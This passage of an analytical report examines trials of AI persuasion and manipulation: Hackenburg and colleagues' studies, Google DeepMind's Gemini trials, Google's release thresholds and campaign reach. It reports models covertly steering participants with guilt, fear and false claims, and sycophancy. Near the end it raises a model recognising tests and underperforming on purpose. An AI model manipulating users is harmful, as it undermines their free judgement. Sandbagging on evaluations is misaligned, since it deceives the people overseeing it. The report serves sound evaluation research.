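The effect also depended on which of eight prompts the researchers gave the model. The basic prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, produced an effect of 8.34 points. A prompt that told the model to supply facts and evidence produced 10.60 points, 27% more. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic prompt: appealing to the listener's own moral values, and *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. A few lines of instructions can therefore change a model's measured persuasiveness by two points or more, so a developer that tries only one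 prompt may underestimate what its model can do.

Personalising the arguments, as many people fear AI will do with voters, added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Some models received the participant's prior attitude and reasons, and in later trials also details such as age, gender and party. The trials tested a short profile in a single conversation. They didn't test a chatbot that has talked to someone every day for a year, which would have far more information about them.

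The number of factual claims seems to explain many of these results. Models that made more checkable claims per conversation were more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The researchers estimate that the density of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion between their models, prompts and training methods. They randomised those conditions but not the number of claims, so something that changes with it, such as the length or apparent expertise of a reply, could explain part of the association.

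When models made more claims, they also tended to make more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and professional fact-checkers largely agreed with its ratings on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the information prompt, only 62% of its claims met that standard, compared with 78% under the other prompts. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive version from August 2024.

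The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In its summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI suggests that a model that has to produce many claims may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material.

Finally, the researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt and training was predicted to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was 26.5 points. The models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of these claims were inaccurate. These conversations are hard to classify under the definitions at the start of the report. The participants received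 reasons, as Simon's narrow sense of persuasion requires, and could in principle inspect them, but hardly anyone can check 22 claims during a chat.

### AI against expert persuaders

In the 2025 paper the researchers predicted that AI might outdo even elite human persuaders, because no person can produce information as fast. They tested this in four further trials between October 2025 and May 2026. The resulting paper appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and the team revised it under its present title in November. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

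In the first three trials, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policies, such as raising the state pension age or keeping the monarchy. A website then matched them live with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. Participants exchanged text messages with the persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated the policy again. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all given the information prompt that had worked best in 2025.

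Hackenburg and colleagues put a lot of effort into finding good human opponents for the AI. They began with 132 ordinary Prolific workers. To find more talented amateurs, they held a four-round knockout tournament with 1,154 people over three weeks and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, and every other group used the same ones. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations.

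The tournament's best performers, the debaters and the canvassers all had a financial incentive to persuade, with prizes of up to £1,000. The best performers and the debaters also earned a per-conversation bonus that rose with their effect relative to the AI's. Canvassers earned £140 an hour. The table shows each group's effect in points over the neutral conversation, and the AI's lead over that group.

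| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers (132) | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers (87) | 4 days' notice, about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 3 weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
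| Professional canvassers (19) | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skill clearly matters, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of ordinary workers. But the AI had a larger effect than any human group, about 13 points in the first trial. It led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Of the participants who began opposed to the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, in case a few brilliant individuals were hidden in the group averages. The best human was a coached debater at 9.9 points, 4 points behind the AI.

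The coaching study tested whether people could learn from the AI that had beaten them. In two four-hour sessions, 43 debaters practised against the AI and read its instructions. They also reviewed their earlier conversations, with notes on how far each had moved the other person, and could see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval (−0.5 to 2.5) that includes no improvement. Eight hours of coaching is short compared with the years these people had spent learning to debate, so the result shows that a short course doesn't close the gap but leaves open whether people could ever close it.

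The most revealing condition slowed the AI down. In the first trial, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In the second trial, the researchers held one group of AI persuaders to a target of 51 words and a delay of about 92 seconds per message. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day:

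next target = (desired average − share of sample collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

For example, if a model's messages have averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words, to bring the overall average back to 51.

With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, although their conversations ran for about the same number of exchanges. The slowed AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. Participants thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less, but they found it more human.

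This fits the explanation from the 2025 trials that AI persuades through the amount of information it supplies. Across the human and AI groups in the first two trials, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasive effect between human and AI persuaders. However, the slowed condition doesn't confirm this explanation, because it changed speed, length and number of claims together. A long, instant reply may also impress people simply because it looks expert.

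The AI's lead also depends on the medium. The human persuaders had to type everything during the conversation, and couldn't paste in text or start writing while they waited for a reply. The researchers set these rules to prevent the use of AI-written answers, but acknowledge that the rules may have slowed the persuaders down. A real campaigner can paste from a prepared fact sheet, which would narrow the difference in speed. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that the AI's lead over canvassers in text conversations with strangers may not extend to face-to-face meetings or to persuaders whom people already know and trust. Still, the trials show that AI beats experts in typed conversation with strangers, which matters in practice because campaigns and fraudsters already hold many such conversations.

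The fourth trial measured donations. The researchers chose Save the Children because the canvassing firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 of the firm's canvassers, then decided how much of their £1 bonus to give. The model had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

In the June version of the paper, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence over the neutral conversation and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, a difference of 10.8 pence. The November revision puts the difference at 14.7 pence and describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The difference is more informative than the ratio, because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect in the June figures ran from zero to 12.8 pence, and dividing by a number that might be close to zero can give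 almost any result. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

The donation trial makes it harder to dismiss the attitude results as politeness, because participants gave up real money. But the sum was less than a pound, and they had only just received it. The trial doesn't show whether the same model could talk someone into a monthly direct debit or out of their savings, and the paper warns that results may differ when more is at stake.

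### Why results vary so much between trials

By contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no significant difference, on average, between AI and human persuaders. It combined seven studies, with 12 separate comparisons and 17,422 participants.

They expressed the result as Hedges' *g*, which divides a difference by the standard deviation so that studies that use different scales can be combined. The average was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If the standard deviation is 25 points, as in the illustration above, 0.02 is half a point on a 100-point scale.

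That average combines very different experiments, so it doesn't predict what any particular model will do. In one experiment, people read propaganda of fewer than 200 words written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. In another, people discussed politics with Claude 3.7 Sonnet over several exchanges. Some studies measured whether people changed their view of a policy, others measured whether they followed advice in a quiz, and one only had people rate how effective a message seemed, which is closer to the rated arguments in the previous section. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

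The researchers tested whether the model, the topic or the format mattered, and none made a significant difference on its own. When they analysed all three together, conversations favoured AI much more than single messages did, and the three features explained 82% of the variation between studies. This is weaker evidence for the importance of format than it appears, because the analysis estimated five effects from 12 data points. With so few data, a statistical model can fit chance patterns almost as easily as real ones, as the researchers acknowledge. One implausible result is that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 persuaded better than GPT-4 once topic and format were taken into account.

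Trials that changed one feature and kept the rest the same give better evidence that design matters. In the 2025 trials, conversation moved people about 3 points more than static text, and the best prompt moved them about 2 points more than the basic one. In the first of the 2026 trials, the AI's lead fell from 8.2 points to 4.6 when elite debaters replaced ordinary workers. In the second, it fell from 4.1 points to nothing when the AI had to write at human speed. Any of these design choices could shrink a clear AI lead or eliminate it.

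The meta-analysis and the 2026 trials are therefore compatible. Hölbling and colleagues closed their search in May 2025, and seven of their 12 comparisons used single messages, most of them written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The 2026 trials used much newer models, long conversations and a prompt chosen for its success in earlier tests. Newer models may well be more persuasive, but these results don't show by how much, because both the models and the study designs changed. To measure progress from one model to the next, researchers would have to test old and new models in the same trial, with thousands of participants.

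## Trials that look for harmful manipulation

In the donation trial, Claude persuaded people to give slightly more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The result doesn't show whether the model manipulated them, and most people wouldn't consider giving a few pence to charity a harm. A trial of harmful manipulation needs a record of the model's tactics, a participant with something to lose, and a judgement that the outcome was bad for that person.

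Trials need to record tactics because two conversations can change people's views by the same amount through very different means. Researchers have to list the tactics they regard as manipulative, define them precisely enough for different readers to apply them consistently, and label thousands of replies. Participants need a stake because moving a slider has no consequences for them. Harm is the hardest part to judge. Someone who changes her mind about a tax may understand it better or worse than before, and a researcher who calls the change harmful has to know what was in her interest. Using a plainly bad choice, such as a worthless investment, would make harm easier to judge, but the researchers would then harm people whenever the model succeeded.

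### How the Google DeepMind trials worked

Akbulut and colleagues tried to meet these requirements in their trials of Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opening view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned about a third of them to each condition:

- **Information cards:** participants turned over six cards that favoured one side, and didn't talk to a model.
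- **Hidden goal:** participants had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a covert goal of winning them to one side. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- **Explicit instruction to manipulate:** Gemini again had a covert goal, but the researchers told it to use specific manipulative cues, such as guilt or false urgency.

Afterwards participants gave their view again and made two decisions, only one of which involved money.

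In the policy studies, participants considered a proposal from their own country, such as building high-speed rail in the UK or replacing Indian farm subsidies with a cash payment. They could then sign a petition and donate some or all of a guaranteed bonus (£3, $3 or ₹180) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary £1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. They could ask to discuss their plan with a professional adviser, and British participants could stake an extra £1 on it. In the health studies, participants chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other less risky. They could ask to consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply.

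The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and they barred participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. At the end, they explained the deception in a video and in writing, then quizzed participants to check that they had understood it.

### Whether the outcomes were harmful

Akbulut and colleagues describe the harm in these tasks as low-level and "ostensible", and treat it as an indicator of larger risks. The EU's AI Act has a much higher threshold. It bans manipulative AI practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

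Most of the outcomes are hard to call harmful. The petition and the campaign group always matched the participant's final view, so anyone who signed or donated was acting on what they believed at the time. The petition is also a less independent check than it seems. If Gemini persuades more people to take its side, more people see a petition for that side, and signatures on it can rise even if nobody becomes more willing to sign.

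In the finance task, the researchers told participants that a replay of past market data would decide what happened to their £1 bonus. They would get back £2 if their chosen strategy grew by more than 5%, 50p if it fell by more than 5%, and £1 otherwise. Because the possible gain was twice the possible loss, staking the bonus made money on average unless a fall that large was at least twice as likely as a rise that large. As the paper defines it, the measure counts everyone who staked the bonus, including those who rejected the fund that Gemini promoted.

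The trials also count a rise in requests for an adviser as a success for the model, which is even odder because a second opinion is one of the better defences against bad financial or medical advice. The trials test whether Gemini can get people to make small commitments more often than cards can. Readers would have to infer from the results whether it could also get people to do something that hurts them.

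### How far Gemini moved people

The researchers turned changes of view into two yes-or-no outcomes. A participant's belief *flipped* if she started on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint. It *strengthened* if she started neutral or on the promoted side and moved at least half of the remaining distance, so someone who began at 60 had to reach 80. They then compared each group that talked to Gemini with the group that read the cards:

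odds ratio = odds of the outcome after talking to Gemini ÷ odds of the outcome after reading the cards

The odds are the number of people who showed the outcome divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 99 people strengthened their belief after reading the cards and 489 didn't, which gives odds of 0.20. After explicit manipulation, 316 did and 328 didn't, which gives 0.96. The odds ratio is 4.76, but people were only about three times as likely to strengthen their belief, since the share who did so rose from 17% to 49%.

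The table gives the odds ratios with their 95% confidence intervals. A ratio of 1 means that Gemini did no better than the cards.

| Outcome | Share after cards | Hidden goal | Explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
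| Policy: donated | 12% | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
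| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health: gave up bonus | 10% | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

Gemini changed beliefs more reliably than behaviour. It clearly affected what people did with their money only in finance, where 62% staked their bonus after explicit manipulation, compared with 52% after the cards. Policy donations rose from 12% to about 15%, which could be due to chance. In health, Gemini with a hidden goal strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did.

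The odds ratios suggest that Gemini was most persuasive about finance and least persuasive about health, and the researchers summarise the results this way. However, the share of eligible participants who strengthened their view after explicit manipulation was highest in health (59%), followed by policy (56%) and finance (49%). Finance has the highest odds ratio because its cards strengthened relatively few participants' views, while the health cards alone strengthened the views of 58% of eligible participants.

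Akbulut and colleagues recognise that the cards may explain part of the gap. They presented the health cards as reviews by members of a focus group and the finance cards as analysts' opinions, and participants may have trusted the reviews more. A developer could therefore make its model look less manipulative by writing more convincing cards.

The researchers also suspect that safety training made Gemini's conversations about health dull. Participants who talked to the hidden-goal version rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health and 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive in health. If safety training is the reason, the health results are much better evidence of that training's effects than of what the model could do without it.

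### What the cues reveal

The cue rates given earlier, 30.3% under explicit instruction and 8.8% under the hidden goal, come from another language model that judged the policy conversations. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging an outside group).

These rates are per reply, and each participant received at least five replies. If cues occurred independently across replies, a rate of 8.8% would put at least one cue in about 37% of five-reply conversations, and a rate of 30.3% would put one in about 84%. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true shares lower. Still, when a developer reports a rate of 8.8% per reply, a large minority of users may encounter a cue.

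When the researchers had Gemini talk to simulated participants, the rates were about twice as high as with real people, at 64.5% under explicit instruction and 22.3% under the hidden goal. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated people behave in conversation, so a propensity figure depends on who the model is talking to as well as on its instructions. In a third set of simulated conversations, Gemini's only task was to help the user decide, and the rate fell to 1.9%. This is reassuring because it shows that the judge rarely flags ordinary advice.

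The judge was right on 95% of clear examples that outside experts had labelled, but it agreed with human labels on only 57% of a set of harder cases. The researchers then asked experts to label a few of these hard cases and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.05 between the experts and lay readers. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge identifies the cues more consistently than lay people do. But 0.15 is very low, and nobody has yet shown that readers can agree on what counts as manipulation in cases like these. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough to trust despite this problem, but a difference of two or three points between two models might not be.

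More cues did not reliably mean more influence, as the comparison of the two Gemini groups in policy showed. The researchers also compared conversations that contained a given cue with those that didn't. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change toward the position the model argued for. Disparaging an outside group, or casting doubt on sources such as the news media, was associated with more change in belief.

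Those correlations don't show that fear and guilt backfire, because Gemini may have appealed to guilt in response to participants who were already resisting. The researchers also tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests, and they revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. To learn what a tactic does, they would have to assign it at random, for example by telling one group of models to appeal to fear and another to avoid it.

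The evidence for a weak link between propensity and efficacy also comes from policy alone, because the researchers had validated their judge only on policy conversations and didn't count cues in the others. In finance, the instruction to manipulate strengthened more beliefs than the hidden goal did, and in health it both strengthened and flipped more preferences. Invented facts might explain part of the difference, since the hidden-goal prompt forbade them and they are not among the eight cues. So a cue count can't replace a trial with people, but it is too early to conclude that manipulative tactics add nothing.

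### Countries, and the trouble with a single score

Results differed by country on all four outcomes in all three domains. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to make both kinds of commitment, so whether they seem harder or easier to influence depends on whether a developer measures beliefs or behaviour.

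These comparisons pool everyone in a country, including those who read cards instead of talking to Gemini. They show that Indian participants responded differently to the tasks as a whole, which might reflect how people there use rating scales or feel about petitions. The policies also differed between countries. To show that the model has a different effect in India, the researchers would need to compare the odds ratios across countries. Their advice to test a model where people will use it is still sensible, because a developer can't assume the effect is the same everywhere.

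These results make a single manipulation score hard to defend. Averaging across domains would let a weak result in health cancel a strong one in finance. Using the highest figure avoids that, but in these trials it comes from the task with the least persuasive cards. Adding propensity to efficacy is worse, because a fall in a model's use of guilt could then offset a rise in its influence. Akbulut and colleagues recommend reporting a profile of results instead of one number. King, writing for Google DeepMind, similarly concludes that developers should test for manipulation separately in each high-stakes setting. Google has released the materials for the studies, so another developer could produce a comparable profile for its own models.

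A profile is more useful to researchers than to the people who approve a release, who have to decide yes or no whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### The threshold

Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1, published in April 2026. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a model reaches the Critical Capability Level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with people, and if that change could reasonably be expected to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

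"Systematically" excludes a model that succeeds only occasionally, and "in identified high stakes contexts" leaves Google to decide which settings count. The influence has to occur in interactions with the model, so a model that writes propaganda for someone else to post wouldn't reach this level, however effective the propaganda was. The definition doesn't quantify "substantially" or "severe". "Additional" implies a comparison with what people could already do without the model.

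Google's threshold concerns outcomes, so the release decision depends mainly on efficacy. Google also measures propensity, but a model could manipulate in every reply and still not reach the threshold if it changed few people's minds. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says that research into manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

### The decision on Gemini 3 Pro

For the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google relied on a smaller trial than the one it published the following March. It had 610 participants in the UK. An adversarial group of 421 talked with a model that was told to win them over and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read cards. The trial measured changes of belief, donations and petition signatures.

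Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the cards on most measures. Google found no statistically significant difference between the two models and reported that the results did not come near the alert threshold. It therefore concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the Critical Capability Level, and released the model.

The trial measured the same outcomes as the later policy studies and covered one country. The March results showed that findings in one domain or country don't reliably predict findings in others. In finance, the odds of a change in belief were three to five times as high after talking to Gemini as after reading the cards. Google therefore based the release decision on a setting in which its model later had only a moderate effect.

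Google's elicitation for this trial also consisted of prompting the model with a goal and a list of manipulative tactics. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, asking the model for facts worked better than two techniques from research on human persuasion, and selecting among drafts could help further. An instruction to use guilt and fear may therefore not show how far a model can change beliefs. But a trial that prompted the model to use facts might measure something other than manipulation, a problem that comes from judging manipulation by its outcomes.

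Outside testers, whom Google did not name, sent an earlier version of the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy. They found few overtly harmful replies. The test measured what the model would write, but the threshold concerns how its conversations affect people. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Kowal and colleagues' report that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade on extreme topics. Differences in the prompts, or in what each team counted as harmful, may explain the gap, but other researchers cannot check this without the testers' methods.

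### When "no better than the last model" counts as safe

Google based its case on the findings that the model was well below the alert threshold and no more effective than its predecessor. Outsiders can do little to assess the first finding because the report's section on manipulation gives no figure for the threshold, so they have to rely on the comparison between models.

The comparison has a reasonable argument behind it. If the public already has Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro is no better at changing minds, releasing the newer model gives manipulators little they didn't already have. This bears directly on the threshold, which refers to *additional* harm. The older model probably hasn't caused a disaster either, since someone would have noticed.

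The argument works only if the older model is safe. Google had no manipulation threshold when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no earlier decision under that threshold shows that the model is safe. Its time in public use is some evidence of safety, but only for harms that people would recognise and trace back to a chatbot. Someone who makes a poor investment after a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, for example, may never realise that the conversation influenced them.

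The trial must also be able to detect a difference that matters. For a yes-or-no outcome that about half of people show, the rough calculation is:

smallest difference the trial can reliably detect = 2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ people per model)

The 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 in the earlier sample-size formula. On the most generous reading of Google's figures, each model had its own 421 participants. If Google divided them as Akbulut and colleagues did, about half could flip their belief and the other half could strengthen it, which leaves about 210 per model for each measure. The result is 0.137, or about 14 percentage points. In the March policy studies, explicit manipulation strengthened beliefs in 56% of eligible participants and the cards did so in 47%, a gap of 9 points. The release trial could therefore have missed a difference between the two models as large as the one between Gemini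 3 Pro and the cards. If the two models shared the 421 participants, the trial could have missed even larger differences.

Treating "no significant difference" as a pass also favors small trials, because the fewer people a developer recruits, the less likely it is to detect a difference. Drug researchers deal with this by running *non-inferiority* trials. They decide in advance how much worse a new treatment could be and still be acceptable, and the treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval stays within that margin. A developer could do the same for manipulation, for example by requiring evidence that a new model flips at most five percentage points more people than the old one. A small trial would then fail because its interval would be too wide. Even if Google's two models had produced identical results, an interval based on 210 people each would have extended almost 10 points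 either way.

Small increases can also add up unnoticed over several releases unless each new model is compared with the same fixed reference (see the earlier section on trials). Google's rules for retesting add to this risk. Google runs the full assessment before the first public release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for later versions if other tests, which cover general behaviour and skills such as coding and reasoning, show meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance. But an update can make a model more persuasive without making it larger, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o, and such an update might not trigger a new manipulation trial.

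The comparison leaves out propensity. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when Google told it to persuade and when its only task was to help a simulated user decide. Google said it saw no evidence that the extra cues made the model more effective, and promised to keep monitoring them and look into further safeguards. If manipulation wrongs people whether or not it works, the new model was worse than the old one, but the threshold cannot reflect that difference.

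Google made a stronger argument in its cybersecurity assessment of the same model. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google then tried it on 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks, and it finished none of them, which is direct evidence that it couldn't yet carry out a complete attack. Manipulation has no equivalent set of harder tasks, partly because realistic ones would hurt people. King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, and that it plans to study audio, video, images and models that can act on a user's behalf. Until harder tests exist, there is no agreed point at which the March odds ratios would become alarming.

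### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, devotes about eleven pages just to assessing manipulation against the Critical Capability Level, while the Gemini 3 Pro report covered the whole subject in roughly two. Elicitation and independent external testing have their own headings but together take up only about a page.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi, a blogger who reviews developers' safety reports, quotes the executive summary of Google's report. In it, Google lists the thresholds that it can't rule out the model approaching without safeguards. The list covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, and the model's ability to evade human oversight, but not harmful manipulation. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological and similar weapons, but none for manipulation. These omissions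 suggest that Google again judged its model to be below the manipulation threshold. They don't show how far below, or whether Argon was more effective than earlier models.

The result of a comparison with earlier models depends on which model the developer chooses. Zvi writes that elsewhere in the report, Google compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. He thinks the clearest example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. A developer with several recent models can nearly always find one that makes the new release look good. In a manipulation trial, it would pick the most persuasive earlier model, because the new model would then show the least uplift. Naming the reference model before the trial starts would prevent this.

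Zvi also reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did. The report discusses this problem, and the possibility that a model underperforms on purpose, under a separate heading in its weapons section. Its manipulation section has no such heading, although the problem could arise there too. The participants in a manipulation trial are real, but the model's instructions could reveal the test because they give it a covert goal and may list tactics to use. If the model then held back, it would influence fewer people, and its developer could mistake that for a lack of ability.

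## From an effect in a study to influence in the world

A persuasion trial starts with someone who has agreed to talk to a model, usually for a fee. Outside the trial, a campaign or a fraudster has to find someone, start a conversation and keep it going before the model's skill at persuasion makes any difference. Afterwards, the person may forget the arguments, hear better ones from the other side, or never act on them. A persuasion trial's *external validity*, the degree to which its result holds outside the study, depends heavily on what happens before and after the conversation.

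### From first contact to action

A campaign can text millions of voters, but most never reply. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used an AI agent to text voters before the November 2026 midterms. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a back-and-forth conversation with the agent. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs such agents, reported about 35,000 conversations from 3 million texts (about 1.2%).

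Other voters start the conversation with a chatbot themselves. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question. Campaigns don't run these chatbots, so they try to influence the answers by other means. CNA's *Exclusive-US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* describes a consultancy's proposal to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The plan was to publish hundreds of policy pages designed for chatbots and buy placements on websites that chatbots often cite.

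Keeping people in a conversation may be easier than getting them to start one. A partner at Vector told CBS News that 10–20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. He sells the service, and an hour of texting can include long pauses, but even a fraction of that hour would match the 9 to 14 minutes people typically spent in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Some of the effect then fades. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author of two large studies of political persuasion by AI, says in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. Changes in other beliefs may last longer. An earlier study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and that the reduction lasted at least two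 months.

Corrections can also undo the effect. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models substantially raised belief as well as lowering it, but later corrections reversed the increase. In an election, opponents and journalists can correct the claims they know about, but they may not see what a chatbot tells someone in private.

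Finally, the person has to act. Researchers usually worry that a change in attitude won't change behaviour, but behaviour can also change with little change in attitude. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk about inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but hardly changed their understanding of the economics. A trial that measured only beliefs could have missed this effect.

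### How many people a campaign would influence

An illustrative calculation shows how quickly the numbers shrink. Suppose a campaign contacts 1,000,000 people, 2% of them have a conversation with its chatbot, 5% of those change their choice of candidate, and 40% of the changes last until election day:

people influenced = people contacted × share who converse × share who change their choice × share of changes that last

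The campaign gets 20,000 conversations, which change 1,000 people's minds, and 400 of those changes last. If all 400 people vote, and each has switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 800 votes, enough to decide only a very close race. The calculation leaves out counter-arguments and the opponent's own chatbot, either of which would reduce the net gain.

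Doubling any one of the three shares doubles the result, so the share that can vary most matters most. The table changes one share at a time while keeping the others at their starting values.

| Share | Starting value | Plausible range | People influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a conversation | 2% | 1.2% to 8% | 240 to 1,600 |
| Change their choice | 5% | 4% to 10% | 320 to 800 |
| Keep the new choice | 40% | 33% to 50% | 330 to 500 |

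The range for conversations runs from Vector's rate to the lowest survey estimate of how many Americans use AI for election information. The range for changes of choice comes from the study of voters described below, and the range for lasting changes comes from Rand's figures. The range for conversations is by far the widest. The total would be 8,000 with the highest survey estimate, 40%, but only 1,000 if every change of mind lasted.

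Before release, a developer can use a randomised trial to measure the share of people who change their choice. It can also measure how many of those changes last, if it is willing to wait a month and question the participants again. The number of people who will have such conversations matters most and has the widest range, but the developer has to guess it, because it depends on who uses the model, in what product, and whom they can reach.

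The trial result is still useful for comparing models. If a new model changes twice as many minds per conversation as the old one, and everything else stays the same, its total influence is twice the old model's, however large that was.

Another problem is that the 5% from a trial applies to people who answer a campaign's text only if they respond to arguments as trial participants do. Many who answer may already support the candidate, so the chatbot cannot convert them. Others may answer because they are lonely or undecided, and may be easier to persuade than the average participant.

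### The sceptical case

Three writers made versions of the sceptical argument in the autumn of 2026. They all accept Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that models can out-persuade experts in a study, but doubt that this gives the models much influence elsewhere.

Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would matter to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the fall in the cost of the conversation itself, because a model doesn't make people any more willing to listen.

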